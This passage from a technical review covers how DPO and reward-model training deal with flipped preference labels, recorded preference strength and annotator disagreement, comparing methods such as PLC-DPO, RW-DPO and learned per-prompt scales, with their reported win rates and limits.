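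Reversing labels seems to matter more than neutralising ties. In an ablation, removing the flipped state lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tied state lowered it only to 57.6%. The largest drop, to 48.9%, came from removing both the initial period of DPO and the rule that relies more on the new loss when one state dominates. However, Cho and colleagues reported this ablation on the benchmarks where the full method showed the clearest trend. The tied state's weight is only weakly related to human disagreement. On a separate dataset, it averaged 0.081 for pairs on which annotators agreed unanimously and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called ties.

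### Learning the weights without trusted labels

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, train a small network to set the weights. The network takes u and the sum of the two responses' implicit rewards, and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. Meta-learning methods like this one usually need a small set of pairs with trusted labels to train the weighting network. Qu and colleagues instead use a consistency test, in which the language model should still prefer the same response after a program translates the prompt from English into Chinese and back.

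At each step, the method makes a trial update to the language model using the current weights. The updated model then compares the responses in another batch of pairs without using their labels, and the method keeps the pairs where the model gives one response at least a 60% chance of being better. The model compares the same responses again under the translated prompts. The method then adjusts the weighting network to bring the second set of judgements closer to the first, and makes the real update to the language model with the new weights.

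The researchers trained Llama 2 7B with 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped. On Reddit summaries, the method beat DPO in about 61% of comparisons at all three rates. On dialogues, it won 65.1%, 74.0% and 40.6% of comparisons, respectively. At the 40% rate, it lost about 17% and tied the rest. The weights distinguished correct labels from flipped ones less clearly as the number of flips grew. With 20% flipped, the average weight on summaries was 0.72 for correct labels and 0.33 for flipped ones. With 40% flipped, the averages on dialogues were 0.52 and 0.50.

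A weighting network trained on trusted labels did about as well overall. On summaries, it did worse with 20% of labels flipped (a 52.8% win rate) and slightly better with 40% flipped (62.6%). A fixed weight of σ(u), with no network, matched the learned weights on summaries with 30% of labels flipped, but its win rate was only 49.4% with 40% flipped.

### RW-DPO's reliability weight

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, published in October 2026, estimates a reliability w between 0 and 1 for each label while it trains the model. With probability w the label transmits the true preference, and with probability 1 − w it transmits the opposite:

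P(recorded label) = w · σ(u) + (1 − w) · σ(−u)

The agreement between model and annotator, which runs from −1 to 1, is m = 2σ(u) − 1. Substituting σ(u) = (1 + m)/2 and σ(−u) = (1 − m)/2 gives

P(recorded label) = 1/2 + (w − 1/2) · m

- At w = 1 this is σ(u), so the pair trains exactly as in DPO.
- At w = 1/2 it is 1/2 whatever the model predicts, so the pair has no effect.
- At w = 0 it is σ(−u), so training treats the rejected response as the chosen one.

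Intermediate values of w have a larger effect than they would as ordinary pair weights. At u = −2, lowering w from 1 to 0.75 reduces the factor in the gradient coefficient from 0.88 to 0.17.

If w were free, the best fit would set it to 1 for every label the model agrees with and to 0 for every label it contradicts. The method, RW-DPO, therefore charges a penalty for departing from full reliability. With s = −log w, the penalty is

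λs − s²/(2a) if s ≤ aλ, and aλ²/2 beyond that

The penalty starts with a slope of λ, so a mild contradiction is not enough to move w away from 1. The slope falls to zero at the saturation weight, w = e^(−aλ). Lowering w further adds no penalty, so a complete reversal is possible with a finite penalty.

Training begins with ordinary DPO and then alternates between two steps. The first step holds the model fixed and updates the weights. It divides each implicit gap by a robust estimate of the spread of all the gaps, because gaps grow during training and a fixed threshold would flag more and more pairs. Unlike PLC-DPO, it doesn't subtract the average, so a negative z always means that the model contradicts the label. It then recomputes m from z, and the new weight is

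w = 1 if m ≥ 0

w = min(1, k(1 − m) / (2|m|(1 + k))) if m < 0, where k = max(0, λ + log(w_old)/a)

The second step holds the weights fixed and trains the model on the likelihood above, using the original gaps. Developers choose a cut c, which sets λ = e^c − 1, and the saturation weight. On the first pass, a label loses weight only if z is below −c. The next table shows where repeated updates settle under two of the paper's settings if z stays fixed:

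| z | Cut 0.85, saturation weight 0.005 | Cut 1, saturation weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −1.5 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| −2 | 0.64 | 0 |
| −4 | 0.55 | 0 |

The first setting is the one that the paper used for language models, and it can never reverse a label.

### Simulations and fine-tuning tests

The simulations used a linear model with known true preferences and flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels. With random flips, the average relative error in the estimated parameters was 0.632 for DPO, 0.406 for robust DPO, 0.394 for PLC-DPO and 0.381 for RW-DPO. A model trained on the correct labels had an error of 0.162. The other three methods improved on DPO almost entirely by estimating the size of the preferences better, since random flips had little effect on the direction DPO learned.

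When only decisive pairs (those with a true gap of at least 3.5) had flipped labels, RW-DPO flagged far fewer correct labels than PLC-DPO, 0.8% compared with 15%. It flagged 95% of the flipped labels, and PLC-DPO flagged 99%. The researchers tuned every method on a validation set with correct labels, which developers may not have.

They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs for two passes through the data. A reward model compared its answers with those of a DPO model trained on the original labels, so 50% means equally good. The researchers gave conservative and robust DPO the true flip rate:

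| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

After one pass, raising the flip rate from 10% to 30% lowered RW-DPO's win rate from 46.2% to 31.6% and PLC-DPO's from 44.8% to 32.6%. After the second pass, neither method got worse as the flip rate rose.

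The final result probably does not come mainly from finding wrong labels. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the unflipped ones. When 10% of labels were flipped, three-quarters of those it flagged were unflipped. PLC-DPO's corrections, recomputed from the final model, fell on flipped labels no more often than chance, yet its win rates were just as high. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped. Part of the benefit may therefore come from limiting the influence of pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels, whether or not those labels are wrong. Although RW-DPO wrote better responses than DPO, it ranked fewer held-out pairs correctly when 30% of labels were flipped (61.2%, against 65.3% for DPO).

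### How much one label can reveal

Even a perfect model could not find every flip. Suppose a method is given the true gap d between two responses and must classify one label as flipped or not, with both equally likely beforehand. The best rule is to classify the label as flipped if it favours the worse response.

This rule can fail in two ways. If no flip occurred, it fails when the annotator honestly preferred the worse response, which under Bradley-Terry has probability σ(−|d|). If a flip did occur, it fails when the annotator preferred the worse response and the flip made the label look right, which has the same probability. The smallest possible error rate is therefore

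σ(−|d|) = 1 / (1 + e^|d|)

The chance that the label is wrong is 50% for an exact tie, 38% at a true gap of 0.5, 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3. When two responses are nearly tied, a flipped label looks the same as a difference of opinion, so no method can reliably clean these labels if each pair has only one.

Flips are usually less common than correct labels, which makes close pairs even harder to judge. If 20% of labels are flipped, the odds that a label favouring the worse response is a flip are 0.25 · e^|d|. A flip is therefore more likely than not only when the gap |d| is above log 4, or 1.39. For smaller gaps, the best rule is to flag nothing.

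Finding all the flips in a large dataset is harder still, because the expected number of mistakes grows with the number of pairs, n. If every pair has the same gap |d|, the expected number is roughly n · e^(−|d|), which is small only when |d| exceeds log n. For UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs, log n is about 11. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves that if a fixed share of the pairs have gaps below some constant, the chance of identifying every flip correctly tends to zero as the dataset grows.

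The paper also proves that, in a linear model, RW-DPO finds the correct direction and the detectable label flips as the data and the true gaps grow. The proof assumes that the starting model already points in roughly the correct direction. It does not cover the language-model runs, which updated weights batch by batch and never reversed a label.

### When the model judges its own labels

These methods all use the model's own predictions to decide which labels to trust, so they can treat a correct label as wrong when the model predicts the opposite. That label may be the most useful one in the batch, because training on it could correct the model's mistake. Suppose longer answers win most comparisons in a dataset, but for a few questions annotators correctly prefer the shorter answer because the longer one contains errors. A model that has learned to favour length will predict the wrong winner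 for those pairs. ROPO may then discard them, RW-DPO may give them less weight, and PLC-DPO may train the model towards the wrong answers.

Cho and colleagues reply that PLC-DPO applies few corrections early on, when the model has learned least. The first fifth of training accounts for 1.9% of the total correction. They also used a separate reward model to check the method on 8,000 held-out pairs with unmodified labels. Given one pair whose label disagrees with the reward model's ranking and another whose label agrees, PLC-DPO gives the first a higher flipped weight about 78% of the time. But this reward model was also the main judge of the trained models' answers, and it could share those models' biases. Agreement among several independently trained reward models would be a stronger check. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the method can go wrong when the trained model and the reference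 model make the same systematic errors.

ROPO's resampling brings back discarded prompts but not the discarded preferences. RW-DPO leaves a label at full weight unless the model clearly contradicts it. Qu and colleagues add a test that doesn't depend on the labels, in which the prompt is translated into another language and back, but a model biased towards long answers will probably still favour them after this change.

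The fine-tuning tests in all four papers flipped labels at random, which is an easy case for self-judgement. Random flips go against the patterns in the remaining data, so a label to which the model assigns low probability is more likely to be wrong. Systematic errors are harder to detect this way because they create patterns of their own. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* describes a case in which a biased minority of labels pulls the initial DPO model in the wrong direction, and RW-DPO then stays close to that model. In its simulations with flips tied to an irrelevant, skewed feature, the average error in direction was 0.591 radians for DPO and 0.566 for RW-DPO, compared with 0.153 with correct labels. RW-DPO removed only about 6% of the error that the flips had added.

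## The case that the weighting matters little

Pair weights may work as intended and still add little. They are partly meant to reduce the noise from unreliable labels, which more data also reduces. Suppose weighting removes a fifth of the random error in a trained model. With a hundred times as many pairs, that error falls to about a tenth, so removing a fifth of it improves the model only about a tenth as much. Sceptics also argue that better responses improve a model more than better weights do, and that some reported gains come from comparing a well-tuned new method with a poorly tuned old one.

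### What developers do

Meta introduced the offset in its reward-model loss in *Llama 2* (2023), where it raised average accuracy by at most half a point. Meta later removed it because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the improvements diminished as the data grew. Meta published no figures for this.

The developers still used preference strength, training only on pairs given the top two of four grades. This filter may have made the offset redundant, because even Llama 2's larger offsets would give those two grades almost the same influence at the start of training.

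Meta also let annotators edit the response they preferred, which produced a third, better response for some prompts. It added a term to the DPO loss that trains the model to imitate the chosen response, partly to stop that response's probability from falling.

Developers still usually discard preference strength, although Lambert notes that using it has improved some models. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training, has no labelled pairs to weight because it takes only the prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, not the recorded responses or labels. The model writes new responses, a reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning uses the scores with a penalty for length. Those scores still reflect how much better one response is than another, so the recipe is evidence that developers can do without pair weights, but not that they can do without preference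 strength.

### The quality of the chosen response

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* makes the argument about better responses in detail. For a given prompt, let π_w(y) be the probability that response y appears as the chosen one, and π_l(y) the probability that it appears as the rejected one. If the two responses in a pair are independent of each other, the model that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

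π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · (π_w(y) / π_l(y))^(1/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This holds even if the labels do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. When β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to π_w, so the trained model simply reproduces the chosen responses.

With a smaller β, the model can do better than the average chosen response. Suppose the reference model writes good and poor answers equally often, and 80% of the chosen answers are good. The trained model then writes a good answer 80% of the time at β = 1 and 94% of the time at β = 0.5. But the quality of the chosen responses still limits the model, because it never learns to write a kind of answer that is absent from them.

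Rejected responses still matter in the formula, since halving π_l has the same effect as doubling π_w. At β = 0.1, either change multiplies a response's weight in the formula by 2^10, or about 1,000. The paper's narrower claim is that replacing one terrible answer with another changes little. If two sets of rejected responses differ only in answers that annotators rarely choose, the trained model gives those answers a low probability under either set.

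A second result covers the case where the chosen responses stay fixed and the model being trained writes the rejected ones. Early in training, the sigmoid factor is close to 1/2 for every pair. The rejected part of the gradient is then proportional to the average of ∇ log π over the model's own outputs. This average is zero, because the probabilities of all possible outputs always sum to one. What remains is

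(β/2) · ∇ log π(chosen)

which is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The next term in the expansion acts as a KL penalty. The approximation requires a small beta.

To test the theory, the researchers collected five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on different combinations of these responses and averaged the length-controlled win rates over three runs. Before this training, the model's win rate was 12.7%.

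| Chosen response | Rejected response | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |

On UltraFeedback, the quality of the chosen response changed the win rate by up to 10.7 points, and the quality of the rejected response by up to 2.9.

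The gap between the two responses also changed in both comparisons, so the researchers built further datasets in which they kept the chosen responses and replaced only the rejected ones. Widening the average gap in reward score from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%. In a second set with worse chosen responses, widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly constant raised the win rate by 7.1 and 8.7 points.

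Fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback responses, with no rejected responses, gave 35.8%, while DPO with fresh rejected responses from the model gave 37.6%. Imitation does not always work this well. Pang and colleagues' model scored only 0.3% after fine-tuning on every chosen response in their data, though their responses, starting model and training settings were all different.

These results suggest another explanation for the success of gap-based weights. A pair with a large gap often has a good chosen response, so weighting by the gap may help by favouring good responses. If so, the gap is an indirect measure of the chosen response's quality. A pair scored 5 and 1 has a larger gap than a pair scored 9 and 8.5, but the second has the better chosen response.

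The experiments did not test this directly, because every pair within a run had the same weight. They compared datasets with different average gaps, whereas weighting changes the balance between near-ties and decisive pairs within one dataset. They also provide some evidence that the source of the rejected responses matters, as it did in Cai and colleagues' coding experiment, and a recorded gap might miss this effect. When the model being trained supplied 10% of the rejected responses, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger gain than any the researchers got by making the rejected responses worse.

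### Comparisons under matched conditions

A new method can appear better than DPO because its inventors tuned it more carefully than they tuned DPO. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that DPO's performance depends strongly on its learning rate and beta. Developers need to tune both for each model, dataset and type of evaluation, and the loss on held-out pairs is a poor guide to the best values.

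Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight losses equally, trying at least six values of beta and four learning rates for each. On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons with reference summaries, including DPO at 91.2%. On Arena-Hard, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 19.0% with DPO, 19.1% with IPO and 21.5% with SimPO, each with an uncertainty of about two points. IPO had the highest length-controlled win rate on Mistral 7B, although Meng and colleagues had found it worse than DPO on the base version of that model.

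Even after tuning, losses that push each response's score up or down separately still did worse on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models than DPO, IPO and SimPO, which depend on the gap between the two responses' scores. But none of the eight losses uses a recorded gap, so the study shows that a constant offset or target adds little after tuning, not what a different offset for each pair would add.

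*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compared DPO variants in a setup based on that of Meng and colleagues and found that none was consistently best. For instruction-tuned models, DPO did well at following instructions, while IPO did well on difficult reasoning.

Li (2026) reached the most sceptical conclusion in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with DPO and 19 alternatives, using five random seeds for each. DPO solved 49.8% of the test problems, robust DPO 50.9%, conservative DPO 50.7%, FocalPO 47.0% and β-DPO 45.8%. After Li corrected for the number of comparisons, no alternative was significantly better than DPO. Li concludes that researchers should work on better data and larger models instead of new loss functions.

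The study is weaker evidence than this conclusion implies. The best alternative beat DPO by 4.1 points, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a useful gain. A software bug also fed the data in the same order whatever the seed, so many of the repeated runs were not independent. When Li fixed the bug and reran five methods with three seeds each, IPO scored 52.2% and DPO 49.1%. That difference looks real, since the standard deviations were only 0.2 and 0.6 points.

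Li also used default settings for every method. SimPO came last with 38.2%, but it ran with a beta of 0.1, while Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5. In a separate comparison at 7 billion parameters, it came first. Here too, none of the methods used graded preferences. The study's "ODPO" is online DPO, an unrelated method.

Li's results on other tests support the sceptics better. Models trained with five methods, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, differed by 19.3 points on the kind of problem they had been trained on, but by only 0.5 points on a harder set of maths problems.

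### Rival methods on HelpSteer3

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, compared methods that do use recorded strength. They trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of 36,299 usable pairs in which people graded each preference from 1 to 3. Each run lasted 150 updates of 128 pairs, so it covered about half the data. A reward model then compared each method's answers to 800 prompts with those of a DPO model. The table gives win rates, with 95% intervals in brackets:

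| Method | Uses the grades? | 8B model | 1B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset equal to the grade | Yes | 54.75% (51.38–58.19) | 50.62% (47.19–53.94) |
| ODPO | Yes | 52.81% (49.38–56.19) | 51.38% (47.94–54.81) |
| MMPO | Yes | 45.75% (42.44–49.19) | 49.13% (45.75–52.44) |
| γ-PO | No | 49.81% (46.44–53.19) | 54.56% (51.31–57.88) |
| SimPO | No | 58.94% (55.56–62.38) | 51.19% (47.69–54.75) |

Of the six results for methods that use the grades, only one is clearly above 50%, and one is clearly below. With the larger model, SimPO, which doesn't use the grades, did better than all three methods that do. This agrees with the DPO results in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where neither an offset nor a multiplier raised the length-controlled win rate by as much as one percentage point.

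The differences between methods in this comparison are less informative than they look. ODPO here uses the first row's loss with the offsets multiplied by 0.75, whereas Amini and colleagues used the logarithm of the gap. The MMPO version here sets a target probability of 0.90 for the weakest grade and about 0.99 or more for the other two. These targets are close to DPO's hard labels, so the experiment hardly tests soft labels.

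The γ-PO result raises a larger doubt, because the smaller model beat DPO with a loss almost identical to DPO's. This implementation uses only each offset's deviation from a base value of 0.02, and a strong penalty keeps the offsets nearly equal, so with the published settings the deviation can't exceed about 0.00004. The interval for the win excluded 50%, but the same model won only 47.25% on a separate set of 400 prompts. Tiny numerical differences between training runs, or chance in the choice of prompts, can apparently produce a lead of four or five points, and the 54.75% for offsets is no larger a lead than that.

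β-DPO failed badly, winning 8.69% with the larger model and 24.50% with the smaller one. Its answers from the larger model were more than twice as long as DPO's. But it won 57.59% with the smaller model on an older dataset, HelpSteer2, so the failure may be due to unsuitable settings. In this implementation, beta falls to its minimum of 0.001 whenever the average log-ratio gap of the selected pairs drops about 5 below its running average.

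### A scale learned for each prompt

Khorasani and colleagues' reply is that strength is useful only if the method also allows for uncertainty, which varies between prompts. People may agree about the better answer to a precise question and disagree about a vague one. The researchers therefore learn a positive scale q for each prompt and combine it with the offset m in one of two ways:

advantage-only (AO): loss = −log σ(u/q − m)

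whole-residual (WR): loss = −log σ((u − m)/q)

AO divides only the implicit gap by the scale, so a larger q increases the gap that the model must reach. WR subtracts the offset first, so the required gap stays the same and q changes only how sharply the loss responds. For an offset of 2:

| Scale q | Gap required under AO | Gap required under WR | Starting coefficient under AO | Starting coefficient under WR |
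|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.76β | 1.96β |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.88β | 0.88β |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.44β | 0.37β |

The allowed range for q is 0.5 to 2, so the scale can change a pair's starting influence by a factor of four or five. Raising the offset from 1 to 3 at a constant scale raises that influence only from 0.73β to 0.95β. In practice, the scale therefore acts as a strong pair weight that depends on the prompt.

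Most prompts in HelpSteer3 have only one pair of responses, which is too little to estimate a separate scale for each prompt. The method first divides the prompts into five groups and trains five pilot models, each on four of the groups. Each pair then gets an implicit gap from the pilot that did not train on its prompt. A small network, trained to fit the pilots' gaps to the offsets, predicts q from the prompt. The scale tends to be smaller where the pilots' gaps exceed the offsets and larger where they fall short, so the final model learns more from prompts on which earlier models could predict the preference.

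The scale may not measure human uncertainty, and Khorasani and colleagues do not claim that it does. Their earlier version predicted annotators' disagreement from the prompt. Its predictions correlated at only 0.015 with the actual disagreement, but the 1-billion-parameter model still won 54.44% of comparisons with DPO.

On its own, the learned scale barely helped the 8-billion-parameter model. AO won 53.31% and WR 55.81%, close to the 54.75% for offsets alone. The large gain came when the researchers also divided each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. This version of WR won 65.31% (62.00–68.56), against 56.56% (53.13–60.00) with the scale held constant. In a direct comparison, the model with the learned scale won 57.69%. Length normalisation may help because, without it, the scale can reflect differences in length, as the researchers prove for a simple case with two prompts.

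The result also held with a different judge. With GPT-4.1 judging responses to 805 AlpacaEval instructions, the full method had a length-controlled win rate of 21.62% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 17.83% for the constant-scale version and 16.39% for DPO. With the 1-billion-parameter model, the full method won 61.50% (58.13–64.81) of the HelpSteer3 comparisons.

This is good evidence for the learned scale and weaker evidence for the grades. No control removes the offset while keeping the scale and the length normalisation, so the grades may contribute little to the final result. SimPO's 58.94% is also slightly above the 56.56% for offsets with length normalisation and a constant scale.

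All the main results come from one training seed, and the intervals account only for the choice of prompts. Three earlier versions of the method gave win rates within one point of each other when the researchers repeated them with a second seed, which suggests less variation than the γ-PO result does. The judge on HelpSteer3 was a reward model, which may share biases with the methods it favours. The researchers tuned most of the rival methods on the 1-billion-parameter model and did not fully retune them for the larger model.

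The method also requires much more computation than DPO. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the five pilots took 1,133 updates in total, and the final model took another 150. The DPO baseline took 150 updates and had no pilots, so the comparison does not show which method is better for the same amount of computation.

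## What a recorded preference gap measures

Methods that use preference strength may add little because recorded gaps measure strength badly. Offsets, pair weights and soft labels based on scores all assume that a larger recorded gap means the chosen response is better by more. Developers take the gap from four main sources, and in each one the number depends on more than quality:

| Source | What the number records | What can distort it |
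|---|---|---|
| Graded human ratings | How far apart one person placed two responses | People use scales differently and change their minds |
| Votes | How many people preferred each response | A trivial difference can win nearly every vote, and opposite tastes can cancel out |
| AI-judge scores | The difference between two scores | Few distinct scores, variation between runs, a taste for long answers |
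| Reward-model differences | A gap estimated mostly from binary labels | Wrong labels and biases in the training data |

### Ratings from people and AI judges

People use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. The share of scores at either extreme ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another. If the same person scores both responses, their generosity doesn't change the gap, because the extra points cancel. But if one person scores a pair 5 and 1, and another with the same opinion scores it 4 and 2, the first gap is twice the second. The study's annotators agreed more when they compared two items directly.

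*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) shows how a simple correlation can overstate agreement between raters. Three raters gave the output of eight systems average scores of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Their scores correlated weakly, at about 0.17. A stricter measure that also counts differences in scale use was only 0.014, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Individual annotators also change their minds. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge 75 pairs again. They chose the same response in 73.9% of the pairs they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better". This is what one would expect if stated strength is informative, but with so few pairs, the 15-point difference could be due to chance.

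A different problem with AI judges is that they give many responses the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge scoring from 0 to 100 used only about 20 distinct values, and 67% of pairs tied. When asked to compare two responses directly, the judge nearly always picked one, which recovered differences the scores had hidden. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that scores also change with the random seed and bunch near the top of the scale. Chosen responses often scored above 8 out of 10, and rejected ones scored only slightly lower. A gap as small as 6.1 against 6.0 may therefore disappear if the same judge rescores the pair.

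Scores and direct comparisons can contradict each other. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports cases in which a judge preferred the response it had scored lower, and others in which it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce such a cycle. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), errors like these depend on how close the two responses are, so a large gap is at least stronger evidence of which response is better than a small one. Asking the judge how sure it is may not help. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), AI judges comparing the relevance of text passages stated almost the same confidence for correct and incorrect verdicts.

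### A large gap or a consistent judge

Votes avoid rating scales, but they have a limit that more votes cannot remove. In the model of noisy judgement behind ODPO, a judge perceives each response's true reward plus a random error. If q is the typical size of that error for a given prompt, then, as Khorasani and colleagues point out, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A beats B) = σ((r_A − r_B) / q)

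A reward gap of 1 with q = 0.5 gives a probability of 0.88, and so does a gap of 4 with q = 2. Even a million votes could not distinguish these two cases, because the probability depends only on the gap divided by the noise. The pair with the typing error from the first section has a small gap and little noise, while two long answers to a vague question may have a much larger gap but get erratic judgements.

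DPO sets the noise to 1 for every pair, so its implicit gap estimates the ratio of the actual gap to the noise. This ratio determines how often a judge picks the better response, so it is the right quantity for discounting labels that might be wrong. Developers who want to know which improvement matters more to the user need the gap itself.

Strength ratings could supply the missing information, but only if annotators use them to express the size of the gap. Someone who ticks "much better" to mean "I'm sure" is still reporting the ratio. Khorasani and colleagues also prove that known offsets can reveal the noise for a prompt only when no single set of response scores could produce them. Suppose A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1. If A beats C by 2, scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit all three comparisons and the noise remains unknown. If A beats C by 3, no scores fit, and in their model the mismatch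 determines the noise. This requires several comparisons per prompt, and only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in HelpSteer3 meet the condition.

Binary labels still carry some information about how strong a preference is, because a network has to fit many related pairs at once. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) ran simulations with known rewards and found that the reward gaps learned by an ordinary Bradley-Terry model correlated with the true gaps. But they note that if a dataset compares poems only with poems and programs only with programs, it gives no basis for comparing quality across the two.

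### Ten reward models vote

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure preference strength without graded labels. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's dialogue data, each with the pairs in a different random order. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, so the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the opposite label.

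The researchers then sorted held-out pairs by this average, divided them into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the group with the largest positive gaps, 54.4% in a group near zero and 16.4% in the group with the most negative gaps. In that last group, the models scored the response that people had rejected higher, and GPT-4 usually chose it too, so these pairs are not weak preferences.

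This is good evidence that the gap predicts whether another judge will agree with the label. It is weaker evidence that the gap measures how much better one response is, since GPT-4 only picked the better response and didn't rate the size of the difference. GPT-4 may also share biases with the reward models.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. The two tenths with the lowest gaps produced models that did worse than guessing, and the next two produced models that did about as well as guessing. The other six gave much better results, but the tenth with the largest gaps was not the best. On those pairs, the training loss quickly fell towards zero while the loss on held-out pairs rose. The researchers attribute this to very clear winners letting the model rely on superficial patterns. Adding an offset for these pairs helped only a little, but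 soft labels helped considerably.

The largest gaps were also the least precise in absolute terms, because the ten models' results varied most for pairs at both ends of the range. In one pair, the chosen response refused to give out a singer's home address and the rejected one offered it. The average gap for that pair was 9.16, with a standard deviation of 0.99. For a pair of similar questions about a user's running plans, the average was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.22. This imprecision doesn't matter for a method that uses only the fact that the first pair is clearer, but it does matter for a squared-error loss that uses 9.16 as a target.

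### Does stated strength predict agreement?

If "much better" means more than "slightly better", other people should agree with it more often. Khorasani and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3 by setting aside one annotator's vote at a time. They kept a vote only if the pair had at least three judgements and all the remaining annotators preferred the same response. They then averaged those annotators' grades and checked whether the held-out annotator agreed:

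| Average grade from the others | Held-out votes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Stronger grades therefore predict agreement, though agreement had little room to improve. Requiring the other raters to be unanimous excludes many of the pairs people disagree about, so the 100% does not describe the whole dataset. The test also can't show whether a grade of 3 means three times the gap of a grade of 1, or whether stronger grades reflect larger gaps or less noise.

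Kaufmann and colleagues compared several measures of preference strength by how much they improved a reward model. Their method, ResponseRank, sorts a small group of comparisons from strongest to weakest. It then trains the model to reproduce that order and to score every chosen response above its rejected one. ResponseRank uses only the order, so the distance between two grades doesn't need a fixed meaning. When the measure depends on an annotator's personal habits, each group contains only that annotator's comparisons.

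One experiment used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair and marked their preferences as clear or slight. Ranking pairs by how many annotators agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the reward-model test, by 3.0 points over the ordinary loss. Ranking by stated strength raised it by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Ranking by response time did badly. People usually decide faster when their preference is strong, but these annotators also had to explain their choices and grade them by category, which may have hidden the effect.

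Agreement was therefore the most useful measure, but it requires several annotators per pair. Because it only counts votes, it also can't distinguish a large gap between responses from a small one that everyone notices.

### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual judgements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and found that disagreement between annotators usually doesn't come from mistakes. This makes it harder to interpret. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs where every judgement was a slight preference or a tie.

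The researchers sorted samples of these pairs by hand, allowing more than one cause for each. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, two responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Unclear prompts were a cause in 20% and 22% of the samples, and factual or other errors in the responses were a cause in 14% and 24%.

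Strong disagreement between annotators is a problem for any method that reduces several judgements to one gap. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. If two people call A much better and two call B much better, the average gap is zero, the same as if all four had called it a tie. A method that gives near-ties less weight would then give less weight to a pair that everyone felt strongly about. The label reliability estimates described earlier also fit such a pair poorly, because they assume that one direction is correct.

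Reward models and AI judges often give these divisive pairs a clear winner. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small reward gap could identify them. They measured this with AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen divisive pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed. Guessing gives 0.50, and the ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. On MultiPref, an AI judge picked a winner in 73.1% of pairs with high agreement and 76.0% of pairs with strong preferences on both sides.

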